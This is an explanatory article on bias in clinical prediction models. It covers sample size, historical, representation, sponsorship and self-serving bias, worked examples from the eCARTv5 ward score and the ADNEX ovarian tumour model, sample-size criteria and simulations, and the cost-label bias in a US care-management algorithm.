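# Bias in the Development of Clinical AI: Sample Size, Historical, Representation, Sponsorship and Self-Serving Bias

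## What does bias mean in clinical AI, and where can it enter?

Clinical AI is software that learns patterns from the records of past patients and applies them to new patients, usually to estimate the chance that someone has a disease or will soon fall ill. Some models analyze photographs of skin, others check for early signs of sepsis, and others help a surgeon choose between a smaller and a larger operation. "Bias" refers to several problems with these models. A model can go wrong because it learned from too few patients. It can work well for most people but badly for a minority. It can also be worse than its published results suggest because the people who tested it had a reason to want good results.

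Five kinds of bias cause these problems: sample size, historical, representation, sponsorship and self-serving bias. The first three mainly distort the model, and the last two mainly distort what doctors, hospitals and regulators believe about it. Telling them apart requires some understanding of how people build and score clinical models.

### How a clinical model comes into being

One example is eCARTv5, a score that warns hospital staff when a patient on an ordinary ward is likely to get much worse. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes how the score was built and tested. A model like this goes through eight stages: choice of problem, data collection, labelling, training, internal testing, external validation or trial, publication, and use with monitoring.

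Developers first choose a problem, and that choice shapes much of the later work. Up to 5% of hospital patients deteriorate, and they tend to do better when staff notice early. The eCART team chose to predict deterioration from any cause, within 24 hours, in adults on medical and surgical wards. Those adults are the target population, the patients the model is meant for. If the team had chosen sepsis alone, it would have needed different labels and built a different tool.

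The team collected data from 901,491 admissions to seven Illinois hospitals between 2006 and 2022. From each record it drew 97 variables, including age, vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' notes. A record contains only what someone measured and wrote down. In one of the health systems where the team later tested the model, trends in breathing rate were often missing, probably because staff there recorded it less often.

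Labelling means attaching to each patient the answer that the model should learn to predict. The records did not directly state whether a patient had deteriorated, so the team used a proxy, a measurable stand-in. A patient counted as deteriorating if the record showed a death on the ward or a direct transfer to intensive care. The team could not tell unexpected transfers from planned ones, so some of these labels presumably mark patients whose transfer was planned.

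In training, an algorithm searches the labelled records for patterns that predict the label. eCARTv5 uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The team divided every hospital stay into eight-hour blocks and trained the algorithm to predict, from the data at the start of a block, whether the patient would deteriorate within it. In most blocks, the patient did not deteriorate. Algorithms of this type can do poorly when the outcome is rare, so the team removed enough of these blocks that those with deterioration made up half of the training data.

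Internal testing scores a model on patients from the same source as the training set. One common method, five-fold cross-validation, splits the patients into five parts, trains the model on four and scores it on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been used for scoring. The eCART team used this method to tune their model's settings. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reserves the term "internal validation" for a separate evaluation of the version already chosen, which excludes tests used to choose among versions.

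External validation tests the finished model in a different place, time or setting. Here, the test covered 1,769,461 past admissions and then 205,946 new ones, scored as they happened, at 21 hospitals in Florida, Wisconsin, Connecticut and Rhode Island. Such tests can show that a simple score works better than a sophisticated product. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, published earlier, compared ward scores across 362,926 patient encounters. eCART performed best, but NEWS, a simple score that a nurse can add up without a computer, beat the other two AI scores. Even a good external validation doesn't show whether patients benefit, because, as Churpek and colleagues note, a warning helps only if staff respond to it and the harm was preventable. Finding out whether patients benefit takes a trial or some other study of the model in use.

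Published results reach other researchers, regulators and buyers. The eCART results were the basis for clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the paper lists AgileMD, the company that obtained the clearance, as an affiliation. Research on sponsorship bias examines ties of this kind, though such a tie proves nothing about the quality of the work.

The last stage is use with monitoring. A hospital connects the model to its live records, staff see the scores and act on them, and ideally somebody keeps checking that a given score still corresponds to the same risk. Small technical differences matter at this stage. When the eCART team compared live scores with scores recalculated later from stored data, the live scores ranked patients slightly less well, perhaps because staff had since corrected or backdated some entries. Using the model also changes the data collected afterwards.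 If an alert prompts treatment that keeps a patient out of intensive care, that patient's vital signs will look harmless in the next dataset because no deterioration followed them.

### How to score a model

This field relies mainly on three measures, and an example shows how they differ. Van Calster and colleagues evaluated ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, in 894 women awaiting surgery. Doctors often treat a probability of 10% or more as high risk and then favour the more extensive operation. Using that threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one performed on a woman with cancer.

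| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High risk (10% or more) | 414 | 164 |
| Low risk (under 10%) | 20 | 296 |
| Total | 434 | 460 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. Here the model flagged 414 of the 434 women with malignant tumours, a sensitivity of 95%. It also flagged 164 women with benign tumours. Of all 578 women flagged, 72% had a malignant tumour, a share known as the positive predictive value. Sensitivity and positive predictive value both depend on the threshold. Raising it reduces false alarms but increases missed cancers.

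AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", needs no threshold. Pick one woman with a malignant tumour and one with a benign tumour at random: AUROC is the probability that the model gave the first woman the higher risk. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 434 and 460 women make 199,640 such pairs, and ADNEX, with an AUROC of 0.91, put about 91% of them in the right order. (Other names for the same number are AUC and, for yes-or-no outcomes, the c-statistic.)

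AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, so it cannot show whether the probabilities themselves are right. That depends on calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. The probabilities that ADNEX assigned to all 894 women add up to roughly 353 malignant tumours, but there were 434, or 23% more than predicted. The model's ranking was excellent, yet it underestimated the risk in this population. Van Calster and colleagues give the extreme example of dividing every ADNEX probability by 100, which would leave AUROC unchanged even though no woman would then reach the threshold for extensive surgery.

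The ward model, eCARTv5, looks weaker on the same measures than its AUROC suggests. Its AUROC was 0.834 in the past admissions and 0.828 in the new ones. At its moderate-risk threshold, though, sensitivity was 51.8% and the positive predictive value was 9.0%, so the model missed nearly half of the deteriorations, and about ten in eleven high scores were false alarms. Much of the contrast with ADNEX arises because deterioration is rare, whereas almost half of the women in the ovarian study had a malignant tumour. The model was well calibrated at low scores but underestimated the risk at high scores.

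### Three meanings of one word

The oldest of the three technical senses is used in statistics and epidemiology, where bias means systematic error in an estimate. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms heavy every morning is biased, but random variation of a kilogram either way would not be bias. *Bias in Analytic Research* (Sackett, 1979) adapted a definition from the physician E. A. Murphy that covers any process which "tends to produce results or conclusions that differ systematically from the truth". ADNEX's shortfall of 81 predicted tumours is an error of this sort. The definition does not mention fairness, and an error counts as bias even if it affects everyone equally.

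Much writing on AI uses "bias" differently, to mean unequal performance between groups. A subgroup is a part of the target population that shares a trait such as sex, age, ethnicity or place of care. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 92% in the 95% of patients who belong to a majority, and 52% in the remaining 5%. If the condition is equally common in both groups, overall sensitivity is still 90%, and reporting only this figure hides a serious failure. Researchers often report results by subgroup for this reason. For eCARTv5, AUROC across racial groups ranged from 0.814 in American Indian and Alaska Native patients to 0.862 in Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander patients. This range is fairly narrow, but AUROC does not show whether calibration and sensitivity are also adequate in each group.

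*Bias in medical AI* (Cross, Choma and Onofrey, 2024) builds on this second sense, defining bias as any factor or prejudice that leads an algorithm to produce "differential or inequitable outputs and outcomes". The word "differential" makes the definition broad, since good medicine can require different outputs for different groups. *Sex and gender differences and biases in artificial intelligence for biomedicine* (Cirillo, Catuara-Solarz and colleagues, 2020) even calls bias "desirable" when a model takes account of real differences between the sexes. Women, for example, break down the sleeping drug zolpidem more slowly than men. The paper calls bias "undesirable" when it involves distinctions that lack good evidence or rest on skewed evidence.

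Psychologists use "bias" in a third sense, to mean distorted human judgement. *Biases in AI* (Hofmann, 2025) starts from a definition of bias as a simplification or distortion in people's reasoning that systematically affects their decisions. *Rolling in the deep of cognitive and AI biases* (Vakali and Tantalaki, 2024) cites a count of more than 180 cognitive biases from six decades of research. Such biases can reach the model through wrong labels, as when a doctor mislabels cases because they take women's chest pain less seriously. They can also affect whoever evaluates the model.

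### The five biases and their names

Sample size bias is the error and false confidence that arise when developers train or test a model on too few patients, or on too few who had the outcome. The name goes back to epidemiology, where David Sackett published a catalogue of 56 biases in 1979, arranged by stage of research from reading up on a field to publishing the results. Thirty-five of them concern choosing the study sample or measuring exposures and outcomes. One is "wrong sample size bias", about which Sackett writes that "Samples which are too small can prove nothing", while samples that are too large can prove anything.

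A small sample causes random error, but it can also cause systematic error through overfitting, in which a model learns chance features of its training set that do not hold in new patients. Testing an overfitted model on the patients it learned from consistently overestimates its performance.

Historical bias arises when a model learns from medical care that was itself unequal, even if the sampling was perfect. Representation bias arises when some of the patients a model will serve are scarce in its data or missing from it. Both terms are common in machine learning largely because of *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019). Its 2021 version identifies seven sources of harm across a model's life cycle: historical, representation, measurement, aggregation, learning, evaluation and deployment bias. Suresh and Guttag admit that "bias" is a heavily overloaded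 word and say they keep it mainly because others already use it.

Their opening example shows why the distinctions matter. A researcher trains a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses them more often in women than in men. She adds records of more women who had heart attacks, retrains the model, and it improves. A colleague who is hiring laboratory technicians builds a model to rate applicants and finds that it rates women too low. He also adds data on more women and retrains, but his model does not improve, because the labels are ratings by people who had already marked women down, and the added data contain the same bias.

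Suresh and Guttag also write the process as a chain of functions. *X* stands for the patients' true characteristics and *Y* for their true outcomes. A sampling function *s* selects the people who enter the dataset. Measurement functions *r* and *t* turn *X* and *Y* into recorded features and labels, and training produces a function *f* that predicts the labels from the features. Representation bias arises in *s*, or in the definition of the population from which *s* draws. Historical bias is already present in *X* and *Y*, so a larger sample drawn in the same way will reproduce it, although deliberate over- or under-sampling might offset it. Measurement bias is their term for a faulty proxy in *r* or *t*.

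Measurement bias and historical bias are harder to separate in medicine than in the algebra. If doctors have long underdiagnosed a disease in one group, "diagnosed with the disease" is a poor proxy for "has the disease", which counts as measurement bias in this scheme. But the cause is past inequity, so the broader definition of historical bias given above also includes it.

Sponsorship bias is the tendency of a study's design, conduct, reporting or publication to favour whoever paid for it. The term comes from research comparing industry-funded studies with other studies. Self-serving bias, a term from psychology, is the tendency of people to judge evidence in the way that benefits them, often without noticing. In clinical AI, it applies to developers who assess their own models. The two biases often occur together, but a doctoral student with no commercial backer can still overrate a model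 that took four years to build.

The five biases cover all three meanings of the word. Sample size bias is mainly error in estimates. Historical and representation bias show up mostly as unequal performance. Self-serving bias is distorted judgement. Sponsorship bias involves both distorted judgement and error in estimates, since people's interests shift a published number.

The definition that Cross and colleagues give does not easily cover this spread. Suppose a company's study reports an AUROC of 0.90 for a model whose true value is 0.80 in every subgroup. The inflated figure does not make the model's outputs more unequal, but hospitals will buy the model believing it performs better than it does. The definition also does not easily cover a sample that is too small for every group, because the resulting model may be equally poor for everyone. However, Cross and colleagues include publication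 among their stages, with entries for the shortage of negative results and for who develops the models and where, so their account covers more than their definition does.

Sackett's catalogue has no entry for sponsorship or self-serving bias, and nothing under the heading for its final stage, publishing the results. The closest entries are "positive results bias" (authors submit, and editors accept, positive findings more readily), "expectation bias" (observers record what they expected to see) and "cognitive dissonance bias" (a belief can grow stronger when evidence contradicts it). Sackett called the catalogue a first draft and asked for additions. The Catalogue of Bias, an Oxford project, continues the work.

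There is still no standard list of biases. Chavalarias and Ioannidis searched more than 17 million articles in the medical database PubMed and found 235 different terms for biases, according to the summary in EASE's *Classification of biases in medical research* (2010). Only forty bias terms appeared in the titles or abstracts of more than 100 articles each. Lists for AI are shorter but no more consistent with one another. Hofmann uses three broad groups, for bias in the input, in the system and in its application. Suresh and Guttag's *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019) listed six sources of harm, and a later version added learning bias as a seventh. The Alan Turing Institute's *Bias Mitigation* has several dozen entries. Its closest matches for sponsorship and self-serving bias are "research bias", which includes the effects of funding, and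 "self-assessment bias".

The same fault can also have different names in different lists. Vakali and Tantalaki count a sample that is too small as one form of representation bias. Cirillo and colleagues list a model that used the cost of care as a proxy for health under "algorithmic bias", but by Suresh and Guttag's definitions it is a clear case of measurement bias.

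## How does too small a sample distort a model?

A clinical model trained on too few patients learns coincidences along with real patterns, and nothing in the training data separates the two. The problem is mainly too few patients who had the outcome. Suppose a hospital has records of 600 patients, six of whom died. Each record lists twenty unrelated traits, and each trait is present in half of the patients and has no effect on survival. The chance that either all six patients who died had a given trait or none of them did is 3%. Across twenty traits, the chance of at least one such coincidence is about 47%. A model trained on records with this coincidence would estimate a near-zero risk of death for the half of patients among whom nobody died. With 60 deaths, such a coincidence would almost never happen.

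Too small a sample can cause overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in its training data. Developers choose candidate predictors, the variables that might help, and the algorithm estimates one or more numbers, called parameters, for each. (A yes-or-no predictor takes one parameter, and a predictor with three categories takes two.) Every estimate is partly due to chance. Because training adjusts the parameters to best fit the training patients, chance adds to the apparent differences between patients. Predictions for new patients are then too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low.

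Statisticians measure this with the calibration slope. They apply the finished model to new patients and fit the equation

logit(true risk) = *a* + *s* × logit(predicted risk)

where logit means the logarithm of the odds. A slope *s* of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. If *s* is 0.45 and *a* is zero, patients with a predicted risk of 90% really have a risk of about 73%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% have a risk of about 27%.

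A slope of 0.45 is plausible. It was the average in simulations by Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2026), in *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, of models for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. They took an equation with nine predictors and ten parameters, based on earlier published work, and treated the risks it predicted as the true risks. In this population, 68% of the women had complications before leaving hospital. The team trained a logistic regression (the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes) on 75 synthetic patients and tested it on 100,000 others. They did this 1,000 times, drawing a new set of 75 patients each time. Of the resulting models, 95% had slopes between 0.17 and 0.83.

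Each redraw also produced a different model. The middle 95% of a woman's thousand predicted risks spanned 66 percentage points on average. With 456 patients per sample, the average slope rose to 0.89 and the span shrank to 25 points.

### Optimism and degradation

A small sample creates two gaps in performance, called optimism and degradation. Optimism is a model's score in its training data minus its score in new patients. Degradation is the best score the same predictors could have given in new patients with unlimited training data, minus the model's actual score in new patients. In the pre-eclampsia simulation, the best possible AUROC was 0.76, while logistic regressions trained on 75 patients averaged 0.68, a degradation of 0.08. If a model that scored 0.68 in new patients had scored 0.85 on its own 75 training patients, its optimism would have been 0.17.

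In sample size bias, optimism is the false confidence and degradation is the error. The usual remedies deal only with optimism. Cross-validation gives a fairer score but doesn't improve the model, so a developer who honestly reports 0.68 still has a model well short of 0.76. Degradation is also harder to see, because outside a simulation nobody knows how good the best possible model would have been.

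### How many patients are enough?

For years the usual minimum sample size was ten events per variable, meaning ten patients with the outcome for every candidate predictor. Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, trace the rule to a 1996 simulation study. Later researchers arrived at other numbers, from five (for weakly correlated predictors and a method that guards against overfitting) to twenty. Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*, object that the evidence for ten comes mainly from simulations of how well researchers can estimate each predictor's effect, which is a different task from predicting a patient's risk. The rule also ignores how strongly the predictors relate to the outcome. Weak predictors need more data because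 their effects are harder to distinguish from chance.

In 2019 the statistician Richard Riley and co-workers proposed three criteria to replace it. The developer calculates the sample size each one requires and uses the largest. The shrinkage criterion limits overfitting by requiring an expected calibration slope of at least 0.9. The explained-variation criterion allows a gap of at most 0.05 between the share of variation the model appears to explain and the share it actually explains. The overall-risk criterion requires enough patients to estimate the average risk to within five percentage points.

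The shrinkage criterion is usually the most demanding. Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2025), in *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models*, print its formula:

*n* = *p* / [(*S* − 1) ln(1 − *R*²/*S*)]

Here *p* is the number of parameters, *S* is the target slope of 0.9, and *R*² is the Cox–Snell *R*² that the developer expects in new patients. The Cox–Snell *R*² measures how much of the variation in the outcome the model explains.

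The formula is based on the likelihood ratio statistic, χ², which measures how well a logistic regression fits its training data. Each parameter raises χ² by about 1 on average, even if its predictor is useless. The calibration slope is therefore roughly 1 − *p*/χ², where *p* is the number of parameters, and a slope of 0.9 means that chance accounts for a tenth of χ². The rest of the formula converts the required χ² into a number of patients.

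For a model with 20 parameters, an expected *R*² of 0.1 and an outcome that occurs in 10% of patients, chance will contribute about 20 to χ², so the total has to reach 200. Each patient adds −ln(1 − 0.1/0.9), or about 0.118, so the model needs 200/0.118, or about 1,700 patients.

The other two criteria require fewer patients. For an outcome this common, the highest possible Cox–Snell *R*² is 0.478. The explained-variation criterion allows a gap of 5% of that maximum, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.81. Putting that slope into the same formula gives 784 patients. The overall-risk criterion requires (1.96/0.05)² × 0.1 × 0.9, or 139 patients. To meet all the criteria, the developer therefore needs about 1,700 patients, roughly 170 of them with the outcome.

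Changing the inputs shows what is wrong with the ten-event rule. All four models below have 20 parameters.

| Outcome frequency | Expected *R*² | Ten-event rule | Riley's criteria | Events under Riley's criteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.05 | 2,000 patients | 3,500 patients | 350 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 2,000 patients | 1,700 patients | 170 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 2,000 patients | 800 patients | 80 |
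| 1% | 0.022 | 20,000 patients | 8,000 patients | 80 |

The rule gives too few patients when the predictors are weak and more than the criteria require when they are strong. (In the last row, the model explains the same share of the maximum possible *R*² as in the second.)

Pavlou and colleagues report that the shrinkage formula in Riley's criteria gives too small a sample when prediction is strong. To reach the target slope, developers may need 20% more patients than the formula gives at an AUROC of 0.80, 50% more at 0.85 and twice as many at 0.90. The formula uses an approximation that works well only when patients' predicted risks are fairly similar, and a model that separates patients well produces very different risks. The 800 in the table is therefore probably too low.

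A more basic problem is that the formula targets the average slope over many imaginary samples, while a developer has only one. Pavlou and colleagues simulated models with an AUROC of 0.7 and an outcome in 10% of patients, choosing sample sizes that gave a typical slope of 0.9. With 12 predictors, the slope fell between 0.85 and 1.15 in 73% of simulations, but with four predictors it did so in only 54%. The model with four predictors did worse because the formula gives it a much smaller sample, and results from small samples vary more. It needed 2.7 times as many patients to raise the chance to 80%. From 18 predictors upward, the two ways of calculating sample size gave similar answers.

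### What developers do in practice

Few developers calculate how many patients they need. Dhiman and colleagues reviewed 119 studies published in July 2020 that had developed a logistic regression model. Nine (8%) justified their sample size, five of them using an events-per-variable rule. The reviewers could calculate Riley's minimum sample size for 94 studies, and 69 of these (73%) had used too few patients. The median study was 75 events short. Many developers had reduced their training sample by setting aside data for testing, but using all their data for training would have brought only one more study up to the minimum.

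The undersized studies had a median AUROC of 0.83, against 0.84 in the studies with enough patients. A reader therefore can't identify an undersized study by its AUROC, partly because some of the studies reported only the AUROC on their training data. Calibration would be more informative, but only 37% of the studies included a calibration plot.

The pandemic produced many small studies. Dhiman and colleagues cite a review of COVID-19 prediction models, led by Laure Wynants, in which 67% of studies were at high risk of bias because their samples were too small. "Risk of bias" here means a reviewer's formal judgement that a study's methods could have distorted its result, not unfairness between groups.

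Developers who use machine learning often have even less data for each predictor. Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology*, examined 152 cancer models from 62 publications. The median was 8 events per predictor for regression models, 3.4 for other single machine-learning models and 1.7 for ensembles, which combine many models into one. The more flexible methods had less data per predictor, although they generally need more. Only 8% of the publications justified their sample size. Collins, Chester-Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology*, still described the datasets behind predictive AI as often too small, with their size rarely justified.

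Test sets are often small too. In the cancer review, the median number of events for validating a model was 50. If a model flags 45 of 50 patients with the condition, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. A model can therefore score well by chance, especially if developers try several models and report the best score.

### Sample sizes for machine learning

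The 2019 formulas apply to regression, where a model's parameters can be counted. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, has no fixed list of parameters. The pre-eclampsia simulation is an example of a general method that Riley and colleagues designed to address this problem. The developer chooses a reference equation, ideally from earlier models, and uses it to generate a large synthetic population whose true risks are known. The developer then draws a training set of the planned size, trains the planned algorithm on it, scores the resulting model on the whole population, and repeats these steps about a thousand times. The spread of the scores shows the range of performance that a single real study might find.

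The pre-eclampsia results below give the average AUROC and calibration slope for six methods, and the range that contained 95% of the slopes. Lasso and ridge are versions of logistic regression that pull the parameters toward zero to counter overfitting. The ward score eCARTv5 uses gradient boosting.

| Method | AUROC, 75 patients | AUROC, 456 patients | Slope, 75 patients | Slope, 456 patients |
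| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.45 (0.17 to 0.83) | 0.89 (0.69 to 1.14) |
| Lasso | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.95 (0 to 3.18) | 0.99 (0.76 to 1.33) |
| Ridge | 0.70 | 0.74 | 1.80 (0.34 to 7.15) | 1.10 (0.82 to 1.50) |
| Random forest, shallow trees | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.97 (0.60 to 1.42) | 1.63 (1.26 to 2.09) |
| Random forest, deep trees | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.56 (0.33 to 0.75) | 0.62 (0.54 to 0.71) |
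| Gradient boosting, deep trees | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.18 (0.07 to 0.24) | 0.22 (0.19 to 0.25) |

A sample of 456 is the minimum under Riley's 2019 criteria, but it is too small for the tree methods. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them because the true risks came from a logistic equation, which suits logistic regression, and the team fixed the number and depth of the trees instead of tuning them.

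Even for regression, 456 patients may be too few. A single study of that size using a Bayesian version of ridge regression had a 70% chance of meeting its target, a slope between 0.85 and 1.15. Riley and colleagues call this probability "assurance". Raising it to 90% took about 1,000 patients, more than twice the official minimum.

The apparent effect of a small sample also depends on the measure. Net benefit scores a model by the patients it correctly selects for treatment, minus a penalty for those it selects unnecessarily. Logistic regressions trained on only 75 patients achieved 88% of the best possible net benefit, but treating every woman without using a model would have achieved the same, because most women in this population had complications.

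Shamsutdinova and colleagues built a similar method into pmsims, a free software package. The user specifies the kind of data, the algorithm and the lowest acceptable performance, and the software looks for the smallest sample at which 80% of the simulated models reach that level. To save computing time, it fits a smooth curve to the first results and then mostly tests sample sizes near the likely answer.

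Shamsutdinova and colleagues also compared pmsims with other methods on three example problems, and the estimates varied widely. For a logistic regression with ten predictors and an outcome in 6.3% of patients, they ranged from 200 patients to 6,000. Different targets explain only part of that spread. For the same target, a calibration slope of 0.90 with assurance, pmsims gave 3,510 patients and samplesizedev, a package from Pavlou's team, gave 940. Shamsutdinova and colleagues call the two packages' estimates comparable, which is too generous for this example, though the estimates were much closer in the other two. On average, machine-learning methods needed five to ten times as many patients as logistic regression.

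Mitsakakis, Liu and colleagues argue in *Sample size calculation for training ensemble machine learning models on health data* (2026) that Riley's formulas give far too large a sample for tree ensembles. They trained random forests and boosted trees on samples of many sizes from 13 health datasets, each with hundreds of thousands or millions of records. For each dataset, they found the sample size at which a model would probably reach a chosen share of the AUROC achieved with the full data. In a Canadian COVID-19 dataset where about 1.5% of patients had the outcome, 670 patients were enough for boosted trees to reach 85% of the best AUROC, while Riley's method gave a sample size of 19,168.

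Most of that disagreement comes from the target. If the best possible AUROC is 0.80, a model meets the 85% target at 0.68, where it has lost 40% of its advantage over chance (0.5). Mitsakakis and colleagues didn't test calibration either. In the pre-eclampsia simulation, gradient boosting with 456 patients had an average AUROC of 0.67, which is 88% of the best possible value and would pass. Yet its calibration slope was 0.22, which means its probabilities were too extreme to be useful. The 670 patients in the COVID-19 example would include only about ten with the outcome. An earlier calculator, designed for untuned models and a 97% target, gives 281,171 patients for a similar tree method on the same data.

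Their objection is stronger for data with very many categories. Some variables in one hospital dataset had so many possible values that Riley's method counted 11,000 parameters, and the formula gave a required sample of 662,957 patients. But the team's software condenses such variables into a few numbers before training, so the count greatly overstates how much the algorithm has to learn. The regression formulas are a poor guide here, even if 1,410 patients, the number that met the 85% target, is too few for trustworthy probabilities.

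### One patient, many predicted risks

Two models can have the same AUROC and calibration across a population and still give the same patient very different risks. To measure this variation, Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, simulated patients with five predictors, two of them pure noise. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers 100 times each, on fresh samples of 500 patients. Both were right about 73% of the time. For patients whose true risk was between 40% and 50%, the middle 95% of predictions spanned 26 percentage points with the logistic regression and 49 with the neural network. With 5,000 training patients, the spans fell to 8 and 15 points.

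Some of the neural network's variation came from randomness in training, which starts from random values and works through the data in random order. When Miller and Blume kept the same 500 patients and changed only this randomness, the network's predictions still spanned about 14 points. This was just over a quarter of the variation from drawing new patients, although they describe the two as comparable in size. The standard logistic regression gave identical predictions every time.

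An unstable risk prediction matters most when it is near the threshold for a decision. Miller and Blume also used data from GUSTO-I, a large trial of heart attack treatment in which 7% of patients died within 30 days. The neural networks' predictions varied most for high-risk patients, who were far above the relevant threshold of about 7%. Retraining could change these patients' predicted risks a lot without changing the decision.

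### Do penalties, pretraining or large datasets solve the problem?

The lasso and ridge methods, which developers often cite in defence of small-sample models, reduce overfitting by penalizing large parameters, but they don't fully make up for having too few patients. In the pre-eclampsia simulation with 75 patients, ridge regression was off by 11 percentage points on average, against 15 for ordinary logistic regression. But the developer has to choose the strength of the penalty from the same few patients, so by chance it may be too weak or far too strong. This is why the lasso's slopes ranged from 0 to 3.18, even though their average was an excellent 0.95. A slope of 3.18 means that the penalty pulled the predictions much too close together. Penalties work best when the sample is already close to adequate, but they also make less difference then.

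Pretraining can also help. A pretrained model has already learned general features from a large amount of other data, such as millions of images, and developers adapt it to their own task. If they keep those features fixed and train only a small final step, they have few new parameters to estimate, so a smaller sample may be enough. This advantage shrinks if they retrain the whole network. Riley and colleagues treat updating an existing model as a special case of developing one, so the same kind of simulation can be used to check the sample size. Developers still need enough local patients with the outcome to find out whether the predicted risks are right.

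Very large datasets remove most of the problem if the outcome is common enough. If only 1% of the eCART team's 901,491 admissions had ended in deterioration, there would still have been about 9,000 events, or more than 90 for each variable. But large sets of records usually have gaps. Martin, Bladon and colleagues (2026), in *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction*, simulated 240 combinations of conditions and found that missing values often pushed the slope below 0.9 in samples that met Riley's minimum. In some cases, models needed twice the minimum sample to perform as well as they did with complete data.

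A large sample also does not remove other sources of disagreement between models. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, studied the same decision as the ADNEX model, whether an ovarian tumour is likely to be malignant. They trained models on samples drawn from synthetic data and applied them to 100 real patients. When only the sample changed, the range containing 95% of a patient's predicted risks averaged 22 percentage points with 400 training patients and 4 points with 10,000. When they also varied reasonable choices, such as the algorithm, the definition of tumour size and the hospital that supplied the data, the average range with 10,000 patients was 39 points, so sampling accounted for the smaller part of the uncertainty in this study. With these choices varied, 11% of models disagreed with the majority about whether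 a patient's risk reached the 10% threshold. Average AUROC stayed at 0.92 to 0.93 throughout.

Even a large dataset can contain too few events if the outcome is rare. A million records contain only about 100 cases of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, or five events per parameter for a model with 20 parameters. A dataset with many events overall can also have very few in a subgroup.

Some developers try to compensate by rebalancing the data, as the eCART team did, or by adding artificial patients who have the outcome. Collins and colleagues advise against this in clinical prediction because it distorts how common the outcome is and can make the model less valid for real patients. The model also still has only the original 100 real cases to learn from.

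## How do past inequities get into records and labels?

Medical records describe the care that people received, which is not always the care they needed. Suppose that 10% of the patients in each of two groups have a disease, and that doctors diagnose 90% of the cases in one group and 60% in the other. The records will show the disease in 9% of the first group and 6% of the second. Increasing the training data from a thousand records to ten million will bring a model's estimates closer to these two figures, not to the true 10%. Perfect sampling would not help either, because the error occurs at diagnosis, before anyone draws a sample.

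Historical bias occurs when past inequities get into records and labels. They can enter through the quantity that developers choose to predict, a measuring device, a formula, or a diagnosis that a doctor missed.

### Cost in place of need

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used. They had its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, along with the patients' insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results. Outside researchers rarely get this much access to a commercial product.

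The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's costs in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

The team tested whether a given score meant the same thing for both groups:

E[*Y* | *R*, white] = E[*Y* | *R*, Black]

Here *R* is the score, *Y* is the outcome of interest, and E is the average. The algorithm nearly passed with cost as *Y* but failed with health as *Y*. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

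Both results can be true because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, on average, than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Every patient in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage doesn't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including transport, the demands of work and child care, distrust of doctors, and doctors' own prejudice. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, as one might expect if treatment often came late. An algorithm that predicts these costs accurately must therefore underestimate Black patients' illness.

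To see how much this mattered, the team simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a real model has to predict a year ahead, so these figures don't show the effect of fixing the algorithm, though people often quote them that way.

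A more realistic test gave a smaller change. The team trained three new models on the same kind of data, again without race, and changed only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
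| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The models differed much less on the usual measures of predictive quality, so a developer who checked only those measures would have had little reason to question the label.

Doctors made the final decisions about most patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the people who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

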